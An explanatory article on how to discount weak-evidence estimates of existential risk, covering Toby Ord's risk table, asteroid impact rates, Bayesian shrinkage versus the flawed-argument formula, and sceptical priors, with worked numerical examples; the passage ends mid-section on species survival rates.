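# Sceptical priors and discounts for weak evidence in estimates of speculative existential risk

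## Speculative risks and the estimates made of them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some existential risks are natural, such as the impact of a large asteroid, and others come from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases or artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Researchers estimate the probabilities of these risks, usually for the coming century, from evidence that varies greatly in quality. Astronomers have surveys of the sky and a well-tested theory of orbits, while people who estimate the danger from AI have had mostly arguments. People have long disagreed about whether an estimate should count for less when the evidence behind it is weak, and how much less.

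Much of the interest in the question comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. This view is influential in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the bioethics podcasters Pierson and Gibert trace longtermism to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two outcomes is greater than the difference between the last two. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because extinction also prevents all the generations that would have followed.

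The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later put numbers to the thought. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left. Suppose 100 million births a year over that time, which makes 20 trillion lives, and suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point:

0.00000001 × 20,000,000,000,000 = 200,000 lives

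The result is an expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a project that will almost certainly make no difference can beat a charity that reliably saves a thousand people. The comparison depends heavily on the estimated reduction in risk. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, the project saves 200 lives in expectation, fewer than the charity does.

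### Ord's table of risks

The best-known estimates come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. They give the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord went through them in March 2020 in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. "Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with human values.

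| Source of the risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total, with some further risks | 1 in 6 |

Numbers this far apart are easiest to compare in factors of ten, also called orders of magnitude. Ord put the danger from AI at one in 10 and the danger from nuclear war at one in 1,000, so he rated AI a hundred times as high, a difference of two factors of ten. His estimates for AI and asteroids are five factors of ten apart, and those for AI and exploding stars are eight apart. Ord wrote in the book that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which is about half a factor of ten in either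 direction. He gave the same margin for every risk, even though the list runs from astronomy to AI.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he had kept the subjective figures in his table apart from the scientific ones elsewhere in the book, and that a reader of the evidence need not feel compelled to accept them. He gave them because words like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten. Nearly four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen, with developments pointing both ways for pandemics and AI. An earlier critique, *Critical Review of The Precipice*, argues that the two largest risks in the table, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI, are far smaller than Ord estimated, and that without those two entries little remains of the claim that the present is a uniquely dangerous time.

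### Counting asteroids

Astronomers estimate how often asteroids strike the Earth by multiplying the number of objects by the yearly chance that a given one hits. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) reports a simulation of five million near-Earth objects in which three struck the Earth, or about 4 in a billion per object per year. Surveys had by then discovered 11,186 asteroids thought to be at least 140 metres across, roughly 47 percent of the total, so the full population comes to nearly 24,000. Multiplying gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, or about one every 11,000 years. Three hits make a small sample, but the effect on the estimate is easy to calculate. Two hits would have given 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate is also broadly in line with one that Ernst Öpik published in 1958, when astronomers knew of far fewer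 objects.

Estimates for larger asteroids agree about as well. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) gives an average of 570,000 to 660,000 years between impacts by bodies wider than one kilometre, and *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects* (2020) gives 750,000 years. The two estimates differ by at most about a third.

More observation improves the forecast for the coming century in particular. When the US Congress ordered a search for kilometre-sized asteroids in 1998, astronomers knew of about 200, or some 20 percent, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, with an estimated 50 still to find. Once astronomers have plotted an asteroid's orbit, they can predict its path instead of relying on an average impact rate. Ord gives the example of asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. The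 chance that one hits the Earth in a typical century is about one in 1.5 million. Astronomers think they have found all four that come near the Earth, and none is on course to hit it in the next hundred years, which lowers the chance for this century at least a hundredfold.

Researchers can estimate how often a hazard occurs from evidence of past events, such as impact craters. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, list asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and space weather among the hazards to which researchers have applied this method.

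Humanity's survival so far sets an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is below one in 2,000 per century. A supervolcanic eruption has about a one in 200 chance of happening this century, but the table lists its existential risk as only one in 10,000 because people have survived such eruptions before. The argument has a known weakness. Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out, so the record may make the world look safer than it was.

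Ord's asteroid estimate also rests partly on judgement. Astronomers can say how often a large asteroid will hit Earth, but Ord had to judge whether humanity could deflect it first or survive on stored food.

### Arguing about AI and engineered pandemics

Ord reached his 10 percent estimate for AI by multiplying two judgments. He gave a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 50 percent matched surveys of AI experts and of the public. He based the 20 percent on an analogy with other species. Humans control their fate because of human intelligence, so a more intelligent entity might come to control the fate of humans. He added that the researchers trying to give AI human values were finding the work extremely difficult. He did not think a critic who preferred an overall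 estimate of 2 percent would be far from his view, because it takes little evidence to shift an estimate by a factor of five when it depends so much on judgment.

Ord based his estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics on an argument about intent. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only insofar as killing helps them spread. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could design a disease to kill as many people as possible. This is a good reason to put the engineered risk above the natural one, but it does not justify Ord's ratio of about 300 over a ratio of 30 or 3,000.

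Estimates can differ widely even when they use the same formal model. To estimate the danger from research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible, some scientists multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Beard and colleagues found that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used this model, as had Fouchier, but that their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45 percent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument.

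A risk is *grounded* when its estimate rests largely on records, measurements or tested theory, and *speculative* when it rests mainly on theoretical argument and hardly at all on observed cases. Many risks fall in between. Ben Garfinkel, in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (2022), compares AI with climate change, where researchers have partly validated models, evidence about past changes in temperature, and precise concepts such as "sea level". AI risk researchers at the time had to work with vague concepts such as "intelligence", rough analogies, observations of systems that might not resemble later ones, and a single case of intelligence evolving. Ord called the case for AI risk the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

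Arguments about speculative risks can also become outdated quickly, whereas the estimated rate of asteroid impacts has not changed comparably since 1958. By the time of *The Precipice Revisited*, language models had replaced game-playing agents as the leading AI systems, and Ord acknowledged that the threat scenario he had focused on in 2020 did not directly apply to them. He thought that competition between the largest technology companies had meanwhile added to the danger.

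The phrase "distance from solid epistemic ground" comes from an exchange about such differences. In a comment on Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that even a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction should be taken at face value if it comes from a robust statistical model of asteroids, whereas a made-up probability might be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agreed that this mattered. He replied that estimates for asteroids or road accidents can stay fairly close to existing data, while estimates for many longtermist concerns have less data to start from and extrapolate further from it. Distance in this sense depends on how little has been observed and how long a chain of inference connects the observations to the conclusion. Lewis wanted to quantify it with a sceptical prior or a discount, and allowed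 that someone who found the whole idea of AI risk outlandish might reasonably cut the estimates by several orders of magnitude.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is the probability, or spread of probabilities, that someone holds before weighing a given piece of evidence or argument. A sceptical prior makes large risks or effects unlikely until evidence shows otherwise. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

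odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

*The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* gives the example of a cancer that 1 percent of patients have and a test whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. A positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, or 9.2 percent. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the cancer. If the test detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy patients, then 90 of the 981 patients who test positive have the cancer.

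The starting point matters as much as the test. If only one patient in 10,000 had the cancer, the same positive result would raise the probability to one in 1,000. Strong evidence removes most of the difference. With a likelihood ratio of ten million, both starting points would lead to a probability of at least 99.9 percent. Applying this to existential risk, Beard and colleagues argue that an imprecise prior does little harm in most sciences, because new evidence keeps correcting it, but has a disproportionate influence on the answer where evidence is sparse.

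Many arguments about speculative risk end in a disagreement about priors. David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of longtermism, told Pierson and Gibert that when he debates effective altruists, the two sides usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence for the boldest claims. They still disagree about priors, and neither side has further reasons to offer. Ord objects to the idea of a deliberately sceptical starting point. He told 80,000 Hours that it may serve a purpose in scientific debate, but that a rational person should take a realistic stance on everything.

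### Weak evidence and distant time

Economists also use the word "discount" for reducing the weight of a benefit or harm according to how many years away it lies. At a time discount rate of 1 percent a year, a harm 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 as much as the same harm today. The economist Nicholas Stern accepted a rate of only 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that future generations will not exist. At that rate, the harm keeps about three-fifths of its weight. Parfit thought it wrong to count people for less merely because they live later.

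A discount for weak evidence reduces an estimate more when the evidence behind it is weaker, regardless of when the harm would occur. Suppose astronomers had tracked a comet precisely enough to know that it would strike in 800 years. A time discount would shrink that harm to very little, while a discount for weak evidence would barely reduce it. The effects would be reversed for a warning that some untried technology will kill everyone next year. *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons* (Minz Woo, 2013) brings the two ideas close together by defending a positive time discount rate on the ground that the effects of present policies become harder to foresee as societies change. But that rate still depends on when consequences occur, regardless of how good the evidence is for any particular one.

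### Two estimates of 10 percent

*The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* describes someone who guesses a prior of 1 percent that aliens exist, guesses that reports of unidentified flying objects are ten times more likely if they do, and arrives at about 10 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for the cancer test. A hospital can follow up its patients to check that about nine in a hundred positives are ill, but nobody can check the figure for aliens that way. Someone who guessed a prior of one in 10,000 would get one in 1,000 from the same reports.

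An estimate may also stay high only because the risk is hard to investigate. Garfinkel imagines two slot machines, each with a 10 percent chance of being the kind that always pays out. One has a model number, so the player can ring the manufacturer and ask about it, while the other is unmarked. The player will most likely learn that the marked machine never pays, and will then put its chance of paying near zero while still giving the unmarked one 10 percent. Garfinkel thinks the player is right to favour the unmarked machine, and that people may likewise be right to worry most about the risk they understand least, even if better information would probably calm them.

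Ord could say that his 10 percent for AI needs no further correction, since he described it as an average over a broad range of possible values. Lewis, too, would take a probability at face value once it includes the discount. The problem is with estimates taken straight from an argument, before anyone has asked how far off such arguments tend to be. If two dangers each threaten a billion lives, and each has an estimated probability of 10 percent, plain expected-value reasoning puts the expected loss at 100 million lives for each, even if one estimate comes from decades of records and the other from a guess.

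## Two formulas for discounting an estimate

People have proposed two main formulas for discounting an estimate when the evidence for it is weak. Shrinkage averages the estimate with a prior, and gives the estimate less weight the larger its likely error. The flawed-argument formula allows for the chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is unsound and a different probability applies. The two formulas can give very different answers for the same estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the use of shrinkage for charities, and Toby Ord, who helped to develop the flawed-argument formula, disagreed in 2011 about how to treat extreme claims.

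### Averaging an estimate with a prior

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for shrinkage in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He disagreed with donors who calculated each charity's expected value from a formula, guessed many of the inputs, and gave to the charity with the highest result. These donors often admitted that their estimates were rough, but thought this did not matter as long as an estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

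Restaurant reviews show what is wrong with this. Suppose a new restaurant has 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The new restaurant has the higher average, but the older one is the safer choice. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, had a formula for such cases:

weighted rating = (v × R + m × C) / (v + m)

Here R is the beer's average rating and v is its number of reviews. C is the average for all beers, which was then 3.66, and m is a constant that the site had set at 10. The formula in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the average rating. A beer with a single five-star review scores (5 + 36.6)/11, or 3.78. Ten five-star reviews bring the score to 4.33, and a hundred bring it to 4.88. With the same constants, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

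BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for setting m at 10. With m at 100, the beer with ten five-star reviews would score 3.78 instead of 4.33. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher value, and that little-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

An estimate of a charity's value, or of the probability of a catastrophe, has no review count. Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Statisticians measure the spread of a bell curve by its standard deviation: about two-thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the centre. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. At Karnofsky's request Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out what Bayes' rule implies when the prior and the estimate error both follow bell curves:

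adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) / (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The weighting follows from the shape of a bell curve, whose height depends on the squared distance from its centre divided by its variance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior's curve by the estimate's, which adds these two terms. The combined curve peaks where their sum is smallest, which is at the weighted average. The adjusted estimate is also less uncertain than either the prior or the original estimate, because the inverse variances add.

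The beer formula is the same rule in another form. An average of v independent reviews has 1/v of the variance of a single review, so its inverse variance is proportional to v. The constant m expresses the strength of the prior as a number of reviews.

Karnofsky illustrated the rule with a prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the answer is 5, halfway between the prior's mean and the estimate. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the answer is 8. If it is 10, a true value of zero is quite plausible, and the estimate raises the answer only to about 0.1.

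Shrinkage also raises estimates that lie below the prior. In the comments on the essay, Ord gave the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test. The population has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the best guess for a second test is below 150. If the test has an error of 5 points, the score gets nine times the weight of the population mean, and the person's estimated true level is 145. The same calculation raises a score of 50 to 55.

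Karnofsky contrasted this with a common kind of caution, in which some donors sensed that their estimates were too optimistic and multiplied them by 1, 10 or 20 percent. He objected that the right reduction depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is, and how far apart the two are, and that a multiplier picked by feel may not reflect any of these. He also rejected the idea that someone without a firm prior can take a rough estimate at face value. People's experience of what their own actions achieve gives them some idea of what to expect, and even a vague prior can matter when the estimate is vaguer.

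Karnofsky did not recommend running the formula for every decision. He thought that people draw on far more information than they can write down, and that a calculation which leaves most of it out can be less accurate than an openly stated intuition. He conceded that trusting intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Amodei likewise said that he had meant the mathematics to show why literal estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculation was much harder. David Barry, another commenter, defended such calculations because they can reveal where two people disagree and how much the disagreement matters. That is a good reason to work through an example, even if the result should not be treated as precise.

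### Sceptical priors in medicine

The phrase "sceptical prior" comes from Bayesian clinical trials. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* describes such a prior as a narrow distribution centred on no effect.

Trials need sceptical priors partly because researchers tend to be hopeful about their own treatments. *A Bayesian re-assessment of two Phase II trials of gemcitabine*, which reanalysed two mid-stage cancer trials, used a sceptical prior to guard against this. The prior's mean was a low response rate, and it left a 5 percent chance that the true rate was above a higher threshold. The paper acknowledged that the 5 percent was arbitrary. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* attributes a similar method to the statistician David Spiegelhalter and colleagues, and warns that a sceptical prior can itself lack evidence. It recommends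 basing the prior on clinical advice or on trials of similar treatments.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives two examples of drugs for which a sceptical prior may be suitable. One is a new drug whose close relatives have repeatedly failed, and the other is a drug likely to improve only slightly on an existing treatment. According to the guidance, such priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

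A sceptical prior is also useful when researchers look at results midway through a trial. Early results could look good by luck, and researchers who use a sceptical prior need stronger evidence before they stop and declare success. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* pairs it with an "enthusiastic" prior, which assumes that the treatment works and so guards against giving up too soon. A completed trial should produce enough data to convince both sceptics and enthusiasts. There is no such data for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a sceptical prior about existential risk keeps most of its influence.

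Shrinkage is also used in medicine. The FDA describes a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide that compared results from Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world. The estimate for each region was a weighted average of that region's own result and the overall result, so each estimate moved towards a figure that drew on data from the other regions.

### Shrinking an estimate of 10 percent

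To see what shrinkage does to a speculative risk, suppose that an argument puts the probability of some catastrophe at 10 percent, and that the prior is centred on one in 100,000 with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Someone with this prior thought, before hearing the argument, that there was about a two-thirds chance that the true risk lay between one in a million and one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, as are the sizes of the estimate error below.

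The calculation is simplest in powers of ten. One in 100,000 is 10⁻⁵ and 10 percent is 10⁻¹, so the formula takes a weighted average of the exponents, −5 and −1. If the estimate error is one factor of ten, both variances are 1, the weights are equal, and the answer is 10⁻³, or 0.1 percent.

With an error of half a factor of ten, the error variance is 0.25, and the estimate gets four times the weight of the prior:

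(−5 + 4 × −1) / 5 = −1.8

This is about 1.6 percent. With an error of two factors of ten, the error variance is 4, and the estimate gets a quarter of the weight of the prior:

(−5 + 0.25 × −1) / 1.25 = −4.2

This is about one in 16,000. The same argument for a 10 percent risk can therefore lead to an estimate 6 or 1,600 times lower, depending on how far off such arguments tend to be.

The same sceptical prior would hardly change the estimate of a well-measured risk. For example, the two estimates of the impact rate for kilometre-sized asteroids differ by at most 0.12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.3. If a 10 percent estimate had an error that small, the prior would reduce it only to 8.8 percent.

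Additional independent arguments can also reduce the discount on a speculative estimate. Karnofsky put much more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, because the combined error falls as independent estimates accumulate. In the example, two independent arguments for 10 percent, each with an error of one factor of ten, would raise the answer from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent. Four would raise it to 1.6 percent, the same as one argument with half the error. Four arguments that relied on the same doubtful premise would not have this effect.

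The formula gives an answer even when it should not. On the forum Less Wrong, which hosted a copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the prior and the evidence in Karnofsky's charts could not both be correct. If someone is sure that a value is near 0, and a precise measurement puts it near 10, they should suspect that one of the two is wrong. Averaging the two to get 5 gives an answer that neither supports.

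Other readers defended the charts as artificial examples. One explained that a surprising result is a reason to rethink your beliefs when you were almost certain the answer lay in a small range and the evidence points outside it. Any particular set of lottery numbers is very improbable beforehand, but nobody needs to rethink their beliefs when they see the results.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the risk example, most strongly when the estimate seems most precise. If the prior is right, an estimate of 10 percent or more should occur about once in 5,800 cases when the error is half an order of magnitude, about once in 430 when it is one order of magnitude, and about once in 27 when it is two. Someone who arrives at the 1.6 percent figure should therefore ask whether the prior is too narrow or the argument is less reliable than it seemed.

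### Median and mean

The answers so far are medians, so the true risk is equally likely to be above or below them. A decision based on expected value requires the mean, which is the average of the possible probabilities weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.1 percent, but the mean, and so the overall chance of the catastrophe, is 0.505 percent, because almost all of it comes from the higher possibility.

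When the uncertainty follows a bell curve in factors of ten, the mean is always above the median:

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × variance)

The variance here is the one that remains after the adjustment. It is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three cases.

| Estimate error, in factors of ten | Weight on the 10% estimate | Median after shrinkage | Mean after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
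| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The gap between the mean and the median grows as the evidence gets weaker. With an error of two orders of magnitude, the mean is more than eight times the median, so using the median in an expected-value calculation would make the discount eight times too large. The prior is also less sceptical than its median of one in 100,000 suggests, because its mean is about one in 7,000.

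We can apply these means to the two earlier dangers, each with an expected loss of 100 million lives before any discount. Suppose the same sceptical prior suits both. If one estimate has an error of 0.12 orders of magnitude, the expected loss from that danger falls to about 91 million. If the other has an error of one order of magnitude, its expected loss falls to about 4 million, and with an error of two orders it falls to about 500,000, though both figures are still a great many lives.

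The difference between median and mean also affects what an "unbiased" estimate means. Karnofsky's essay described errors that multiply the true value by a random factor with a mean of 1. In the comments, Guy Srinivasan pointed out that this conflicted with the mathematics, in which the factor had a median of 1. The table uses a median of 1, so the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

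If repeated estimates instead averaged out to the truth, most would be too low, to make up for a few that were much too high. An estimate of 10 percent would then be stronger evidence of a large risk. The means in the example would rise to about 4.6, 1.4 and 0.4 percent. With the largest error, the discount would be a factor of 23 instead of 190. Srinivasan did the calculation for Karnofsky's model and found that the general point still held, since large adjusted estimates remained very hard to get when the error was large.

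A scale based on factors of ten works less well as probabilities approach 100 percent. A bell curve centred on 10 percent with an error of two factors of ten has nearly a third of its area above 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. The prior removes most of this problem in the example here, where impossible values account for less than half a percent of each mean in the table, but higher estimates need a different scale.

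The usual remedy is to work with the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. Odds can rise without limit, so no part of the curve falls on impossible values. Odds and probabilities are almost equal when small, so the change of scale then makes little difference. With an error of half an order of magnitude, the estimate of 10 percent shrinks to a median of 1.7 percent instead of 1.6. For an estimate of 90 percent with the same error and prior, the median is 37 percent on the log-odds scale and 9 percent on the log-probability scale. The log-odds scale is therefore better for estimates much above 10 percent.

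Medical statisticians use a related scale for treatment effects. *Bayesian adaptive trial designs for evaluating low-risk programmatic changes for quality improvement* set its sceptical priors on the logarithm of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success under two programmes. The 95 percent range for the odds ratio was 0.82 to 1.22 under its moderately sceptical prior and 0.92 to 1.08 under its extremely sceptical one. On the logarithmic scale, both ranges are symmetrical about no effect.

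### Allowing for a flawed argument

The other formula deals with the possibility that an argument has gone wrong altogether. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, began with a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The report cannot include the chance that its own argument is unsound, so a reader has to add it:

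P = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

P is the overall probability of the catastrophe, and q is the chance that the argument is sound. The argument's own estimate is p₁, and p₀ is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Take an argument for a 10 percent risk that has only a 5 percent chance of being sound, and suppose that the risk is one in 10,000 if it is not:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.0051

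The result is about 0.5 percent, a twentieth of the original estimate. Nearly all of that 0.5 percent comes from the chance that the argument is right.

The formula raises the estimate in the case that most concerned Ord and colleagues. Suppose that the report's argument is 99.9 percent likely to be sound, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 if it is not:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

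The reader's estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander (2010) likewise separates the confidence that an argument gives its conclusion from the confidence someone should have after allowing for mistakes in the argument.

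A 99.9 percent chance of soundness may be too high. Ord and colleagues cited research that found about 6 in 100,000 papers in a biomedical database had been retracted. A statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Most retractions were due to honest error. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, because some flaws go unnoticed, though the rate may well differ between sciences.

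An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The yield prediction for the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test failed in its model. The bomb's designers left out the contribution of lithium-7, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital studies implied that about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses were wrong.

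The paper's main case was the safety of particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the analysis had calculated.

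The safety case did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody could have observed a world in which the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. When they corrected the argument, they found an even lower risk, of less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in an argument therefore does not prove that its conclusion is too optimistic, although it does mean that people had relied on the original figure for partly wrong reasons.

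For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of destruction would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues argued that nobody should assume so low a figure without a further argument. This standard is demanding because people must estimate a risk for a situation in which, by assumption, their best understanding has failed.

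A flaw in one argument is less dangerous when separate arguments support the same conclusion. The first argument in the collider's safety analysis was that any black holes it created would evaporate. If that was wrong, black holes made in the same way by cosmic rays should have kept an electric charge and stopped inside the Earth, where they would already have done harm. If that was wrong too, such black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three such arguments were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. As with shrinkage, the benefit depends on the arguments being independent.

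One might object that a flaw in the argument only makes the risk more uncertain, and could as easily mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues replied that almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion. They added that doubts about the argument should lower very high estimates. The formula therefore doesn't generally support either alarm or reassurance.

The paper also said that the adjustment matters little for moderately high probabilities, where it might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. This holds when the argument is very likely to be sound, but with q at 5 percent, the formula cut an estimate of 10 percent by a factor of 20.

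### Choosing between the formulas

The flawed-argument formula can never give less than q × p₁. With a 5 percent chance that the argument is sound, an estimate of 10 percent cannot fall below 0.5 percent, even if the risk is zero when the argument is unsound. Shrinkage has no such floor. In the worked example, an error of two orders of magnitude brought the mean down to one in 1,900, and larger errors would bring it closer to the prior mean of one in 7,000. For the flawed-argument formula to give one in 1,900, q would have to be only about 0.4 percent.

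This was the heart of the disagreement between Karnofsky and Ord. Ord commented on the GiveWell essay that he agreed with adjusting estimates in the light of a prior, and cited *Probing the Improbable* as an example of his own work on correcting naive estimates. Karnofsky answered that the paper used one of the methods he opposed. He pointed to a passage in which the paper allowed a 90 percent chance that its own reasoning was flawed. Even then, it calculated, a reader should raise a report's estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million:

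0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

Allowing for a 90 percent chance of error, which sounds very humble, reduces an estimate by only a factor of ten. Karnofsky thought this way of allowing for doubt could make an aggressive claim look conservative, a worry that grows with the stakes. Ord replied that the method was fully consistent with Bayesian probability but used a different prior. He thought bell curves, whether in ordinary units or on a logarithmic scale, were wrong for cases like the one in the paper. He said there were very good reasons for this but did not give them, and Karnofsky still thought a bell curve was a more reasonable approximation than Ord did.

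Ord was right that both formulas can follow from Bayes' rule. Shrinkage assumes a smooth prior in which values become steadily less likely further from the centre. The flawed-argument formula assumes two separate possibilities, that the argument holds or that it does not. But Karnofsky's complaint does apply to anyone who chooses q by feel, because an estimate far from the prior is itself evidence that something has gone wrong, and so should lower q.

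Suppose someone gives an argument an even chance of being sound before learning that it yields a risk of 10 percent. In the worked example, a sound argument with an error of half an order of magnitude would yield 10 percent or more only once in 5,800 cases. If unsound arguments do so one time in ten, an unsound argument is 580 times as likely as a sound one to give this result, and q should drop from 50 percent to about 0.2 percent. This lowers the floor from 5 percent to 0.02 percent. A less sceptical prior would reduce q much less.

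Which formula to use depends on the kind of doubt. Shrinkage suits doubts about amounts, where an estimate is informative but its inputs may all be somewhat off. For example, someone might accept Ord's reasoning about AI but think that the chance of losing control might be 4 percent instead of 20. Allowing for an error of that size, a factor of five, would shrink Ord's 10 percent to a mean of about 1.2 percent under the prior in the worked example.

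The flawed-argument formula suits doubts about whether the reasoning works at all. If intelligence does not lead to control in the way that Ord's analogy with other species suggests, his 20 percent loses its basis, and it would be misleading to treat the failure as a modest error around that number. The same is true of a calculation with the wrong units or a safety case with a missing mechanism.

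Many speculative estimates raise both kinds of doubt, and the two formulas can be used together. The estimate is shrunk to allow for ordinary errors if the argument is sound, and replaced by the prior if it is not. With the prior from the worked example, an error of half a factor of ten, and a 50 percent chance that the argument is sound after taking its conclusion into account, the combined estimate is half of 2.7 percent plus half of one in 7,000, or a little under 1.4 percent.

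Neither formula should repeat a correction that the estimate already contains. If Ord's 10 percent for AI already reflects a prior that such catastrophes are unlikely, a reader with the same prior who shrinks it again would count that prior twice. A reader with a more sceptical prior should adjust only for the difference between the two priors. This requires knowing what the estimate would have been from the argument alone, and published estimates of existential risk seldom separate the effect of the argument from that of the prior.

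## Choosing the sceptical prior

The worked example of shrinkage used a prior centred on one in 100,000, with no reason given for that number. Discounting a real estimate requires a prior for the claim that a particular danger will end humanity this century. Forecasters usually take a prior from a reference class, a set of similar cases in which they can count how often something happened. No reference class contains an extinction of humanity, so people have based priors on how long humanity has survived, the fate of other species and the record of earlier warnings.

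### How long species last

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. They assumed that the yearly risk μ had stayed constant, so that the chance of surviving for t years is:

chance of survival = e^(−μt)

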